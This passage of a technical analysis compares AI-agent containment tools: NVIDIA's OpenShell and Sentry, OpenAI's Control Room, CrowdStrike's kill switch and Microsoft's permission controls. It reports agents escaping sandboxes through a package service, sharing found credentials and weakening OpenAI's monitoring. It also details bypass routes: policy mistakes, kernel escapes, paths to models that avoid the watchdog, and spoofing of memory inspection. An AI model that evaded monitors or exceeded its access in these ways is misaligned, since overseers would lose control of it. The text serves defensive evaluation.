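The 0.1.x design is clearly more tamper-resistant than the one it replaced, because the agent can no longer reach the supervisor's process by breaking out of its own. The supervisor still relies on software on the agent's side to identify the calling program, so an agent that took over that software could presumably pass one program off as another. The rules on hosts, methods and paths would still apply, because the supervisor checks those against the traffic itself.

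OpenShell fails the requirement to be small enough for complete analysis. The supervisor decrypts traffic, answers DNS queries, rewrites credentials and interprets several kinds of message, and a mistake in any of these could let a forbidden request through. The file and system-call limits depend on the whole Linux kernel. NVIDIA wrote OpenShell in the programming language Rust, which prevents many common memory errors but not errors of logic. NVIDIA's phrase "formal verification" refers to the policies, and the prover doesn't check whether the code enforces them correctly.

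When the agent runs in a container, the most serious weakness is the kernel it shares with the host. Landlock and seccomp still restrict a process that escapes the container, but the kernel enforces both, so a flaw that let the agent run code inside the kernel would defeat them. An agent might also trick an unrestricted process on the host into acting for it. NVIDIA's *Which AI agent sandbox enforces kernel-level isolation instead of just container-level?* (2026), a promotional page from the week of the release, is therefore only partly right to claim that nobody can bypass Landlock and seccomp by escaping the container.

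NVIDIA's security guidance, which is more cautious than its marketing, covers the possibility that a process escapes its container. It recommends a Kubernetes feature called user namespaces, which would limit that process to an ordinary user's powers on the host. User namespaces are off by default in OpenShell, and NVIDIA has not verified that they work with its plug-in for graphics processors. Many companies that run AI models on their own NVIDIA chips will therefore have to test the two together or do without user namespaces.

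A virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel, so the agent could not reach the host through a kernel flaw alone. This is probably the best choice for an agent that handles hostile material. It is still only one barrier, and some of OpenAI's agents took over the virtual machine around their sandbox in July. For cases where an attacker fully controls the host, NVIDIA offers Sentry, which runs on separate hardware.

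### Harm through permitted channels

NVIDIA warns in its security guidance that the agent can send workspace files or its conversation history to any host it is allowed to contact. That includes the accounting service. A draft payment usually has a free-text field, and the invoice policy doesn't limit what the agent writes there.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for tool calls. If the accounting service used MCP, a policy could allow a tool that creates drafts and forbid one that releases payments. The policy could not limit a draft's amount, because OpenShell checks the tool's name and accepts any arguments. OpenShell also relays the service's replies without checking them against the policy, so it would not stop hidden instructions in a supplier's record from reaching the model.

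NVIDIA partly addresses this with middleware, software that can inspect, change or reject the content of a request before the supervisor adds a credential. OpenShell includes one example, which removes one common type of access key from text but isn't guaranteed to find every such key. The invoice company could write its own middleware to reject any draft above €10,000. By default, OpenShell blocks the request if the middleware fails. Middleware seems the right place for such limits, though the company would have to write and maintain another program.

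OpenShell would have blocked direct connections in the July intrusion, as OpenAI's own controls did, but the agents got out through the package service. Agents that install software need a source of packages, so an operator would probably have permitted that service. Rules on methods and paths might have blocked some of the agents' requests to it, but they would not have fixed the service's flaws or removed its own connection to the internet. NVIDIA's claim that its platform could have prevented the intrusion therefore depends on how an operator would have configured it.

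### Policies that allow too much

A small omission in a policy can open a large hole. These changes to the invoice policy would all look minor to a reviewer:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Leave out `enforcement: enforce` | The supervisor logs forbidden requests but forwards them |
| Leave out `protocol` and the rules beneath it | Any request to the accounting service passes |
| Replace the rules with `access: read-write` | The agent can submit data anywhere on the service, including to payment release |
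| Write `/v1/drafts/*` for the second path | The rule also covers `/v1/drafts/88/release`, because `*` matches across slashes |
| Write `/**` as the program | Any program in the sandbox can use the rule |

The first is the most dangerous because the rest of the file still looks correct. OpenShell denies unlisted destinations by default, but its default for individual requests to a listed destination is `audit`, which only records violations. Blocking from the start can break an agent's work, so NVIDIA advises developers to watch the log first, correct the rules and then switch to `enforce`. That makes sense during a trial with test data, but if a developer forgets to switch to `enforce` for a live finance system, OpenShell will record payments that violate the policy without blocking them.

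OpenShell catches some mistakes itself. It rejects a policy that makes the entire file system writable or contains an empty list of rules. It would also reject the second change in the table, because the accounting service uses a stored credential and OpenShell does not normally send credentials over connections it cannot inspect. The prover could find the third and fourth changes if the company had written a stricter maximum policy.

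Naming the permitted program gives less protection than it appears to. The invoice policy names Python, and the fingerprint identifies Python regardless of which script it runs. A rule can also match through a parent process, so a program that Python starts may inherit its access. NVIDIA advises naming the specific program that needs each destination. This works well for a tool with one fixed purpose, but an agent that writes its own scripts will usually need an interpreter such as Python.

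### Approvals that people wave through

When the agent tries to reach a destination outside the policy, OpenShell blocks the attempt and shows it to an operator. If the operator approves, the gateway adds the destination to the policy. The permission lasts through restarts until somebody destroys the sandbox, so a sandbox that runs for months can accumulate access that nobody would have granted all at once.

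Other companies' tools can make it easier to approve requests carelessly. ShoreGuard's *Approval Flow* describes a dashboard for OpenShell in which a reviewer can narrow a request before accepting it or undo a decision afterwards. The dashboard also has an "Approve All" button, which accepts every queued request.

NVIDIA has tried to improve the requests and reduce the number that people see. Its *Use Policy Advisor* describes an optional feature in which the agent drafts a narrow rule after a refusal and a developer reviews it from outside the sandbox. The developer approves the exact rule, and the agent's reasons are only background. This is sensible because a model that has picked up hidden instructions may write a convincing explanation.

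OpenShell can then approve some proposals automatically, but if the prover reports any findings, the proposal goes to a person with an example of the access it would add. NVIDIA's examples of findings are a new destination that the agent could reach with a credential, a new type of request, and access to the internal addresses where cloud machines obtain their own credentials. The examples don't include a new destination that needs no credential, although NVIDIA says data could also leave that way. A company should test that case before turning on automatic approval.

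Recreating the sandbox erases all approvals. The invoice company could do this every night, though some requests would then reappear the next day. If a request kept coming back, someone could consider adding it to the written policy, with more time to decide than a pop-up request allows.

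## Sentry, a hardware watchdog on a separate processor

Anyone who takes full control of a server can switch off its monitoring programs, change their settings or feed them false information. This limits OpenShell's guarantees when it runs on the same server as the agent. An agent may not need full control to weaken monitoring. Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that OpenAI disclosed on 20 October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened parts of the company's internal monitoring during coding tasks.

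Sentry is NVIDIA's attempt to put the monitor out of the agent's reach by running it on a processor that the agent's server does not control. A monitor inside the server can query the operating system to find out which program opened a file, but one outside has to infer this from network traffic and raw memory.

### A second computer inside the server

A data processing unit (DPU) is a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. It replaces an ordinary network card but has its own processor cores, memory and operating system, so it can run security software that the server cannot stop. Sentry runs on NVIDIA's BlueField-4, which NVIDIA says can enforce network and file rules at up to 800 gigabits per second. The previous model, BlueField-3, handles 400, according to NVIDIA's deployment guide *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026).

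NVIDIA's main design for Sentry is the Vera Rubin POD, a data-centre system that has 40 racks and 1,152 GPUs according to The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026). Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) reports that Rubin GPUs run the models, while Vera CPUs run OpenShell and the software that manages agents and their tools. Sentry runs on BlueField-4, which sits on the only path between the agent's server and the model.

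This is a good place for a watchdog because an agent needs its model at every step. In July, OpenAI's agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and from a base at Modal, but the models choosing those commands were still on OpenAI's side. A watchdog that cuts the connection to the model can stop an agent from choosing its next step, no matter where its commands run.

### One request through Sentry

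Suppose the invoice agent runs in such a system and has just opened a new invoice. Sentry handles the next exchange with the model roughly as follows, based on NVIDIA (2026), a technical post from 21 October, and NVIDIA's earlier description of the underlying software.

1. The harness sends the text of the invoice to the model. The request leaves the server through BlueField-4.
2. DOCA Tower, Sentry's gateway, intercepts the request, decrypts it and checks it against the company's rules. Tower is a proxy, a program that relays traffic between two others, and NVIDIA built it on an open-source proxy called Envoy. The rules use the format of Open Policy Agent, an open-source tool for making access decisions.
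3. DOCA Argus, a second component, finds out what is running on the server. It reads selected parts of the server's memory directly, without using the server's processor. It identifies the version of the Linux kernel, uses a matching map to find where the kernel keeps its records, and works out which processes are running and in which containers.
4. Sentry combines the two sources. A rule can require that the request come from a container with an approved fingerprint, and that the programs in it match an approved list of software. Sentry can also verify the agent's identity and the authority somebody delegated to it, according to Biometric Update.
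5. Tower forwards a permitted request and inspects the model's reply on the way back. If the reply asks the harness to create a draft payment, Sentry can examine that tool call before the harness receives it.
6. Sentry links the exchange, the policy decision and the agent's access to tools in one record, which NVIDIA calls a contextual activity record. An auditor could use it to find out which rule allowed a draft and what software was running at the time.

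The conversation with the model doesn't show everything the agent does. The model may issue a command to run a script, which may then open forty files without any further message to the model. Sentry has to catch those actions through Argus or the script's network traffic.

Another NVIDIA component, DOCA Vault, can control file access from the DPU. BlueField presents remote storage to the server as if it were a local drive, so every request to open, read or write a file passes through the DPU first. The company could use this to keep the invoice folder read-only even if an attacker took over the server's operating system. But according to Lockwood in *vera bluefield 4 stx*, Vault works only with file storage, not with object storage, the S3 type that many cloud applications use for documents. Lockwood helped create another company's storage architecture for the same hardware, so he knows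 the design well but has a stake in it.

### What quarantine stops

Sentry can block an agent's access to something or cut its communications, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* (2026). The headline of Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* is dramatic, but the article describes Sentry as a safety net, not a universal off switch.

If Sentry quarantined the invoice agent, the agent would lose access to its model and probably to the accounting service. A script the agent had already started could keep working on local files until OpenShell or an operator ended the process. A script on another company's server would keep running, and Sentry could only refuse its messages. NVIDIA promises in its 21 October press release that Sentry "quarantines and stops" an agent, but does not define either word. A buyer should ask whether stopping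 an agent includes ending every process it started.

Administrators can also order a stop. The software company ServiceNow has a product called AI Passport that carries its customers' policies to both OpenShell and Sentry. According to NVIDIA's release, revoking an agent's access this way takes seconds.

Robots need a different kind of stop, because disconnecting a robot arm from its model does not make the arm put down the crate it is holding. NVIDIA's safety system for robots, Halos for Robotics, extends one it first built for self-driving cars. Robot safety depends on speed, force and the distance to the nearest person, none of which a network watchdog measures. A quarantine could still be useful if a robot's software tried to enter another system, but it would have to trigger the response that the operator approved in advance, such as lowering the crate and then holding still. The component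 that carries out that response has to keep working after the model is disconnected.

### Isolation and judgement

Sentry's independence comes from hardware, but most of its decisions do not. For the invoice agent, the difference looks like this:

| Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Can the agent change Sentry's rules or erase its records? | The separation between the server and the DPU |
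| Did the request go to an approved service? | A fixed rule, applied to traffic that Sentry can read |
| Is the container running only approved software? | Argus's interpretation of the server's memory |
| Is the agent drifting from its task? | An AI model's estimate |
| Is the invoice genuine? | The agent's own model, or the clerk who releases the payment |

If the BlueField DPU works as designed, no program on the server can alter Sentry, whatever privileges the program has gained. Sentry's records are tamper-evident, meaning any later change would leave a detectable trace. This protects the records from the agent, but an administrator with access to the DPU might still be able to stop the recording.

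Argus's detection is less reliable than NVIDIA suggests, because an attacker who controls the kernel can also write to the memory where the kernel keeps its records. NVIDIA calls the server's memory "the authoritative source of truth" and claims that detection stays intact even if the operating system is compromised. The hardware does guarantee that Argus reads what is really in memory, but not that the kernel's records there are true.

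Argus also detects departures from a program's usual behaviour. This relies on the idea that containers started from the same image should behave alike, which is reasonable for a web server that does the same job all day but less so for agents, which are useful partly because they write new programs for new problems. NVIDIA lists the start of a bash shell, a standard program for running commands on Linux, among the events that Argus can flag. A coding agent may start bash hundreds of times a day. The operator would have to exempt coding agents from this check, and would then lose the warning for the agents most able to do damage.

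For less clear-cut behaviour, Sentry can use specialised AI models to classify an agent's messages. These models can run inline, holding each message until it is classified, which can prevent an action but delays every message. They can also run out-of-band, classifying messages while the agent carries on, which adds no delay but may detect a problem only after the action has happened.

Models that judge other models make mistakes. Biometric Update describes an experiment with OpenShell in which agents tried to gain write access to a protected code repository over ten 30-minute sessions and two 2-hour ones. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions, and its only error was approving a malformed proposal that included write access. A fixed check in OpenShell then rejected the resulting policy, so the agents never changed the repository. No fixed check would catch a draft of a forged invoice, however,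 so Sentry would let it through, as OpenShell would.

### Encrypted traffic

Tower decrypts requests much as OpenShell's supervisor does, so programs on the agent's side normally have to trust Tower's certificate. Some programs accept only the destination's certificate and would fail to connect. Others encrypt their data before putting it in a request, so Tower could not read the data even after decrypting the request. The operator can block such traffic, which may break legitimate software, or let it pass unread.

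Any program can inspect the certificate it receives, so NVIDIA's claim that Sentry operates beyond the agent's "knowledge" is doubtful. But the claim that Sentry operates beyond the agent's reach does not depend on secrecy.

BlueField can also act as a simpler firewall that filters encrypted connections by address and port without decrypting them. This would stop the invoice agent from contacting an unknown server, but address rules could not distinguish a draft from a payment.

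Inspecting everything takes computing power. Tetrate's *doubling envoy throughput on nvidia bluefield 3*, a software vendor's report on its own tests, compares two ways of running Envoy on a DPU with 16 processor cores. The faster version moved encryption from those cores to the network hardware. The test is relevant to how much traffic a gateway like Tower can handle, but it did not measure the time needed to stop an agent.

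### Models reached by another route

Sentry's control of the only path to the model depends on how the operator connects the machines, so a change in the layout can remove that control. The technology services company WWT writes in *data protection becomes the foremost strategic priority* that every flow that crosses Ethernet between racks crosses a BlueField-4. But the racks also use NVLink, which connects chips directly and does not pass through the BlueField-4. The main compute rack holds 36 Vera CPUs alongside its 72 GPUs. If an operator ran an agent on one of those CPUs, the agent's requests to a model in the same rack might never reach Ethernet. Running agents in the POD's separate CPU racks avoids the problem, so operators should treat that placement as a security setting and check it after every change.

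A small model can also run on an ordinary processor, without any connection to the GPUs. Default-deny network rules could prevent an agent from downloading one, and Argus might notice an unfamiliar program, but controlling the path to the main model would no longer control an agent that used the small one.

Other routes begin outside the data centre. If an employee runs the invoice agent on a laptop with a key to a commercial model, its traffic doesn't pass through the company's DPUs. The company can reduce this risk by keeping such keys off laptops. A model provider could also accept requests only from servers that prove they are running a watchdog, which would require attestation.

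The July intrusion used a different indirect route, a package service with its own internet connection. NVIDIA puts a BlueField-4 in every compute and storage system of the Vera Rubin platform, so such a service could have had its own DPU. A rule on that DPU might have refused connections to Hugging Face, but someone would have had to foresee the need for it.

### Flaws in the watchdog

NVIDIA's claim that attackers "cannot tamper with or bypass" the policies that BlueField enforces is true only if the software on the DPU has no serious flaws. The DPUs in Tetrate's test ran Ubuntu, a general-purpose version of Linux, and Sentry adds a full proxy, a policy engine, a program that interprets raw memory, and AI models. This is far too much code to analyze completely, as Anderson required of a reference monitor.

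The software also has to process data that the agent controls. Tower reads the agent's messages, and Argus reads memory that the agent's programs have filled. A bug in either could let the agent attack the processor that is supposed to contain it. This could be worse than an ordinary escape, because the DPU can read the server's memory, decrypt its traffic and control its storage.

Putting the monitor on a DPU is still probably an improvement, because an agent would have to break out of its sandbox and then find a second flaw in different software, without administrator access to the machine it was attacking. This depends on operators keeping the two systems separate. If the same administrator password opens both the server and the DPU, for example, an agent that steals it needs no second flaw. NVIDIA's deployment guide also warns that managing large numbers of DPUs can become complex and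 error-prone without automation, and wrong settings caused several of the failures at OpenAI.

### Attestation and confidential computing

Attestation is cryptographic evidence that a machine is running the hardware and software it claims to run. As the machine starts, it takes a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it. A verifier on another machine then sends it a random number. A protected part of the chip signs the fingerprints and the random number with a secret key. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of approved versions. The random number prevents the machine from replaying an old answer.

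Attestation would matter most to the invoice company if it rented its servers. The company could refuse to release the key to the accounting service until it had verified that the cloud provider's DPU was genuine and running an approved version of Sentry. Otherwise, it would have to trust the provider on both points. NVIDIA describes BlueField's protected environment as attestable and Sentry's activity data as attested, so the design provides for such checks.

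In attestation, a correct fingerprint shows only that the software is the approved version, which may still contain a flaw or enforce a bad policy. Evidence collected at start-up is also little help in detecting an attack an hour later, unless the machine keeps measuring itself.

Confidential computing protects data while a program is using it, usually by encrypting the program's memory so that other software and the machine's administrators cannot read it. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists it among NVIDIA's security tools for agents, for both single- and multi-GPU systems. It could stop a cloud provider's staff from reading suppliers' bank details while the invoice agent works. It would not stop the agent from sending those details to the wrong place, because it does not restrict the agent's own actions.

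Confidential computing may also interfere with a watchdog. Argus works by reading the server's memory, which confidential computing is meant to prevent outsiders from doing. A company that wants both might have to give up some of the memory inspection, or allow the DPU into the protected area and trust it with everything there. Network checks would still work if Tower could decrypt the traffic, but the suppliers' details would then be readable on the DPU.

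### What is available

At the September launch, Sentry was an optional reference design, a blueprint that manufacturers can build from, and it required supported hardware. On 21 October NVIDIA included it in a larger blueprint, the OpenShell Reference Architecture. NVIDIA describes the architecture as "now available" in its release, but also says that many of the products and features in the release are still "in various stages" and will be offered when and if they become available. Dell, Cisco, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro are among the manufacturers building systems for the architecture, and the Spanish banks BBVA and Santander are exploring it.

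The October release adds Google, Meta and OpenAI to the companies working with NVIDIA's design, but still names neither AMD nor Intel. OpenShell can run on other companies' chips, but Sentry needs NVIDIA's BlueField-4. The October architecture also covers smaller NVIDIA machines for running agents locally, but the release describes Sentry only on BlueField DPUs, so those machines may not include the hardware watchdog.

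NVIDIA has said since September that Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent within milliseconds. The release gives no test conditions or measurements for that figure, or for its claim that Sentry increases the number of agents a system can run by up to 20%. No independent test of either claim appears to have been published by early December 2026.

The figure is believable for a request that plainly breaks a fixed rule, since network hardware can drop a connection very quickly, but much less so for harm that somebody has to recognise first. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September a model in training reached the live internet through a DNS misconfiguration. OpenAI's monitoring, which uses AI models to review reasoning and tool use, flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the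 alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the July incident, the same system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox.

A useful test of Sentry would measure the time from the agent's first forbidden action, rather than from its detection, until none of the agent's processes could affect anything. It would also include actions that no fixed rule covers and count how often Sentry interrupted legitimate work.

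## Stop controls and permissions from OpenAI, CrowdStrike and Microsoft

In November 2026, OpenAI and the security company CrowdStrike each introduced a control for stopping agents. OpenAI's stops the model, while CrowdStrike's mainly cuts the agent off from its model. Microsoft was then previewing a control that narrows an agent's permissions as it works. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that companies are building several layers of control because a powerful AI system runs across many machines and can't be shut down from a single point.

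### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI built Control Room after a model in training reached the internet in September. Monitoring caught the model quickly, but the run continued until staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

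Control Room, which OpenAI announced on 9 November, takes the run's own code out of the decision. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes the process:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation. If the job uses agents, it needs an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that the job is safe enough to run.
2. The job's code requests a unique ID from Control Room.
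3. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request with the ID. The engines then refuse the job's requests.

Researchers can also order a stop. One order applies to every model and engine working for a job, but if agents from several jobs cooperate, somebody has to identify and stop each job. OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because the engines share a small amount of uniform code, whereas research jobs are scattered across teams and change often. Anderson's reference monitor is based on the same reasoning.

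OpenAI promises that *Control Room* will halt output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay comes from a cache of recent answers, which the engines use so that they don't have to check every request with Control Room. An engine can therefore briefly act on an approval after Control Room has withdrawn it. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

If Control Room itself fails, the engines refuse all requests until it returns. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that this rule already covered research on OpenAI's most advanced models and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. Refusing everything is safer, but anyone who could take Control Room offline could halt OpenAI's research. The company also checks continually for models running outside the system. The engines need a reliable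 way to confirm that an ID belongs to the job presenting it. This matters because OpenAI's research jobs shared one login until early July.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* says that the research process may keep running after a stop, but without receiving model output. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used Control Room or how many false alerts have led to a stop. Outsiders can learn from the published design but cannot verify the 35-second figure.

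Control Room covers only OpenAI's research. The company has separate systems for taking down the models it offers to customers, so Control Room would not stop an invoice agent that uses one of those models.

### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

CrowdStrike designed its Kill Switch for companies that run other developers' agents. It is part of Falcon Guardian, a product that finds and monitors agents on a company's computers. An authorised administrator triggers the switch, and an audit trail records each use. According to CrowdStrike's press release, the switch stops the running agent, prevents it from restarting on the chosen machine or group of machines, and cuts off its access to the company network.

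CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch currently does less than its name suggests. In its release, CrowdStrike promises to end an agent "at its root, where it runs", but says the switch works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". The gateway is a central point that relays messages between agents and their models, and an endpoint is a device such as a laptop or server. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the feature can block an agent's access to models through the gateway, but that controls for endpoints, cloud systems, identities, applications and browsers were still in development. On its blog, CrowdStrike (2026) likewise describes the launch as control over model access and a foundation for coordinated containment.

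Blocking the gateway, like a quarantine by Sentry, can leave a script running on the agent's machine, and it has no effect on a model that the agent reaches some other way. In a longer release, CrowdStrike (2026) makes this argument against its competitors, warning that tools that monitor only the network "go blind" when an agent runs a local model. The gateway stop has the same weakness until the endpoint version arrives.

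Falcon Guardian's software on the device can also observe what such an agent executes. The product can use hooks as well, which are points inside products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex where outside software can inspect prompts and block actions. CrowdStrike acknowledges that hooks miss the model's replies and cannot catch every action. Hooks are also part of the harness, so they need protection from the agent they are supposed to check.

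Requiring a person to trigger the switch prevents a faulty detector from shutting down useful work, but it delays the shutdown while that person notices the alert and decides. The product is proprietary. Its audit trail shows customers what the switch did but doesn't let outside engineers examine how it works.

### Microsoft's permissions and execution containers

Microsoft's approach can leave the agent working with less access. Abdo (2026) announced the new controls on 19 October in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*. The controls include Dynamic Permissions, which gives an agent only the authority it needs for an approved task, and only while the task lasts.

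The invoice agent would start with no standing permissions. When a clerk assigned it a batch of invoices, it would receive access to the folder and the right to create drafts. Those rights would expire when the batch was finished. The agent could never receive a right that the clerk lacked, and the company could require a person's approval for actions with serious effects, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026). The agent would have its own identity, so the clerk could keep working if the company withdrew the agent's access.

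*How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026) describes Dynamic Permissions as of 17 November, when it was still in preview. Its features include separation-of-duties rules, which keep one account from holding two powers that are dangerous together. The invoice company could use such a rule to stop any agent from both drafting and releasing a payment, even if the clerk it worked for could do both.

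A task-based permission can't tell whether the agent has been misled halfway through the task. Microsoft therefore adds a continuous risk assessment, which combines signals from the agent's identity, data, device and network activity. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026) gives the example of an expenses agent that reads hidden instructions in an outside document and attempts something unrelated to expenses. The system could respond in several ways:

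- block writing but still allow reading
- restrict which resources the agent can reach
- require a person's approval for important actions
- isolate the environment in which the agent runs
- stop the agent.

Microsoft's Guardian Agents are AI agents that can recommend these measures or apply them within rules that people set. This should be faster than waiting for an administrator, but a mistake could interrupt legitimate work or leave a compromised agent with too much access. Blocking writes is only a partial remedy, because a read-only agent can still leak data through permitted channels.

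Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) are sandboxes that restrict AI agents on the Windows machine where they run. SC Media's *Microsoft introduces execution containers for AI agents* reports that a developer lists the files and network resources an agent needs, and the Windows kernel enforces the list while the agent runs. A hypervisor, software that separates virtual machines, supports the isolation. MXC also works in the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on Windows. Microsoft introduced MXC in June and announced general availability in early October, according to Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu*.

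An MXC execution container could keep the invoice agent out of the payroll folder on a laptop, while Dynamic Permissions could take away the agent's right to create drafts in an online accounting service. MXC's limits apply from the start, so they do not depend on an alert.

MXC is the easiest of these controls for outsiders to reuse. Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check* describes it as a software development kit and a policy model, "not a product you buy". Other developers can build agents on it, but they depend on Windows for enforcement, and Microsoft does not publish the Windows kernel's source code.

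| | Control Room | AI Kill Switch | Dynamic Permissions | MXC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | An order from a researcher or monitoring system | An administrator | A change in the task or, with Microsoft's related controls, in risk | Nothing; limits apply from the start |
| What it cuts off | Model output for one job | Model access through the gateway; endpoint stop still to come | Permissions the agent no longer needs or should not use | Files and network resources outside the policy |
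| What keeps running | The job's own code | Programs on the device, including any local model | The agent, with less access; the employee's account | The agent, inside its limits |
| Use by outsiders | None; OpenAI runs it internally | CrowdStrike's customers | Microsoft's customers, in preview | Developers of agents for Windows |
| Inspection by outsiders | A published description | An audit trail for customers | Customers can examine their own settings | Developers can examine their policies, but not the Windows kernel |

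### Stopping, revoking and undoing

Suppose the invoice agent has followed instructions hidden in a forged invoice and written a script to create a draft payment for each of 400 invoices. The script uses the agent's key to the accounting service. By the time somebody notices, the script has created 30 drafts, and a clerk has released three of them.

Stopping the model prevents the agent from making new decisions, but the script already has its instructions and can create draft 31 without the model. Control Room and CrowdStrike's gateway would leave the script running if it could still reach the accounting service.

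Ending the script's process stops the remaining drafts, but it doesn't stop copies of the script on other machines or a task that the agent has scheduled inside another service. An operator needs to find everything the agent started, which is much easier if the runtime has kept a record.

Revoking the key makes the accounting service reject it, no matter which machine sends it. In July, OpenAI's agents shared credentials that one of them had found, so stopping that agent alone would have left the others with working credentials. But revocation doesn't stop a program from changing local files. It can also be slow to take effect, because some services accept a signed access token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid.

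Revoking an agent's access can mean removing its permissions or replacing its credentials. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026) explains that Microsoft's identity system for agents keeps credentials in a "blueprint" and permissions in separate agent identities. One blueprint can have many identities. If an attacker stole the blueprint's credentials, removing the invoice agent's permissions would protect the invoices but might leave the other identities exposed, so the company would also have to replace the credentials.

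None of these steps undoes what has already happened. The company can delete the 27 unreleased drafts, but it has to ask a bank to recover the three payments, and it can't take back data the agent has disclosed. An abrupt stop may also create new errors. If the script stopped after creating a draft but before marking the invoice as processed, the next run could draft the same payment again. Before restarting, someone has to compare the log with the accounting records.

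In a serious case, it is usually better to stop the model first, then end the processes and revoke the credentials as quickly as possible. An agent that loses a permission while its model is still running may look for another way to finish its task. CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, describes agents that take unauthorised actions when they meet an obstacle. If Microsoft's system only narrows an agent's permissions and the agent's requests are then repeatedly refused, that should count as a reason to stop the agent completely.

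### How much an agent can do before it stops

A simple formula estimates an agent's exposure, meaning the number of actions it can take before a stop takes effect:

**N = r × (d + s)**

Here N is the number of actions, r is actions per second, d is detection time and s is stopping time. Detection time runs from the first harmful action to the order to stop, so it includes the time somebody takes to decide.

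Suppose an agent performs five actions a second and a monitor needs 60 seconds to detect a problem and order a stop. With Control Room's maximum delay of 35 seconds, the agent can take 5 × (60 + 35) = 475 actions. A near-instant stop would reduce that to about 300, while instant detection with the same 35-second delay would reduce it to 175. Detection matters more here because it takes longer, but each second cut from either stage prevents five actions.

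In the September incident, by contrast, most of the delay came after the alert. The alert came within 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours after it. At the illustrative rate of five actions a second, the agent could have taken at most 4,500 actions before the alert and about 45,000 after it. An automatic order through Control Room could have reduced the second figure to 175. If staff had instead used the full 30 minutes that OpenAI now gives responders to establish that a severe alert is false, the agent could have taken another 9,000 actions before the 35 seconds began. The advertised stopping time is therefore a poor guide to the total delay unless the company also reports how long its decisions take.

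Faster detection has drawbacks. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Automatic stop orders from a monitor save decision time but make false alarms more disruptive.

An operator can also reduce r. If the accounting service accepted only one draft a second from the agent, the same 95 seconds would allow 95 drafts instead of 475. Requiring a person to approve each payment may reduce the rate to a few an hour. These limits work even when nobody has detected a problem.

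The formula counts actions but does not measure the harm they cause. The timeline of the July intrusion contains about 17,600 actions over several days, an average of roughly one every 20 seconds across all the agents involved. At that rate, the agents could take only four or five actions in 95 seconds, but one of those actions could be the theft of an administrator's key. The formula also assumes that the rate is constant and that the stop ends all activity. If a script survives the stop, its actions continue after s has passed.

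### What a joint stop would require

The invoice agent might run on a Windows laptop, have a Microsoft identity, and reach an OpenAI model through CrowdStrike's gateway. Control Room covers only research, so it could not help stop this agent today. OpenAI would have to connect the systems that serve its customers, and those systems would need to stop one agent without cutting off everyone else's access to the model.

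The companies would first need to confirm that they were referring to the same agent. Control Room identifies a job, CrowdStrike can target a machine, and Microsoft assigns the agent an identity. Some system has to link the job, machine and identity when the agent starts, and extend that link to any helper agents it launches. Microsoft's agent registry could provide part of this link. Its discovery tools recognise 60 types of local agent, including Claude Code and Codex, but the registry would not help OpenAI stop a job if only Microsoft's products could read it.

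They would also need to agree on what a "stop" order means, since it could mean refusing new model output, ending every process or withdrawing every permission. A useful order would specify the required effects and a deadline for each. It would also have to reach every machine where the agent could restart, because CrowdStrike's block on restarting applies only to the machines an administrator has chosen.

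Each system would have to verify who sent the order and whether the sender had authority over the agent. Without this check, an attacker could shut down a company's agents with false orders. The invoice company should be able to stop its own agent everywhere, but not another customer's agent, even if both use the same model.

Finally, every system would have to report back. CrowdStrike might confirm that the gateway was closed while a script was still running, and Microsoft might confirm that it had removed a permission while an old access token was still valid. The operator could then deal with whatever remained. In September, people at one company were unsure whether a run should have stopped. Such confusion is likely to be worse when three companies each control part of the agent.

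TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists other stop controls from Straiker, JetStream Security and Trust3 AI, and related products from Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. With OpenAI, CrowdStrike and Microsoft, that makes eight companies, and connecting each one directly to every other would take 28 links. If they shared a common format for stop orders, each company would need to build only one link.

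## The Open Secure AI Alliance and its proposed incident exchange

Competing companies need somewhere to agree on common formats, including one for stop orders. One candidate is the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that NVIDIA launched on 27 July 2026 to develop open security tools for software and agents. Of the eight companies with stop controls or related products, CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco belong to it, but OpenAI does not. The alliance's first formal proposal, which is unrelated to stop orders, is for an exchange through which companies would report what went wrong with their agents and learn from one another's failures.

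### From launch to the Linux Foundation

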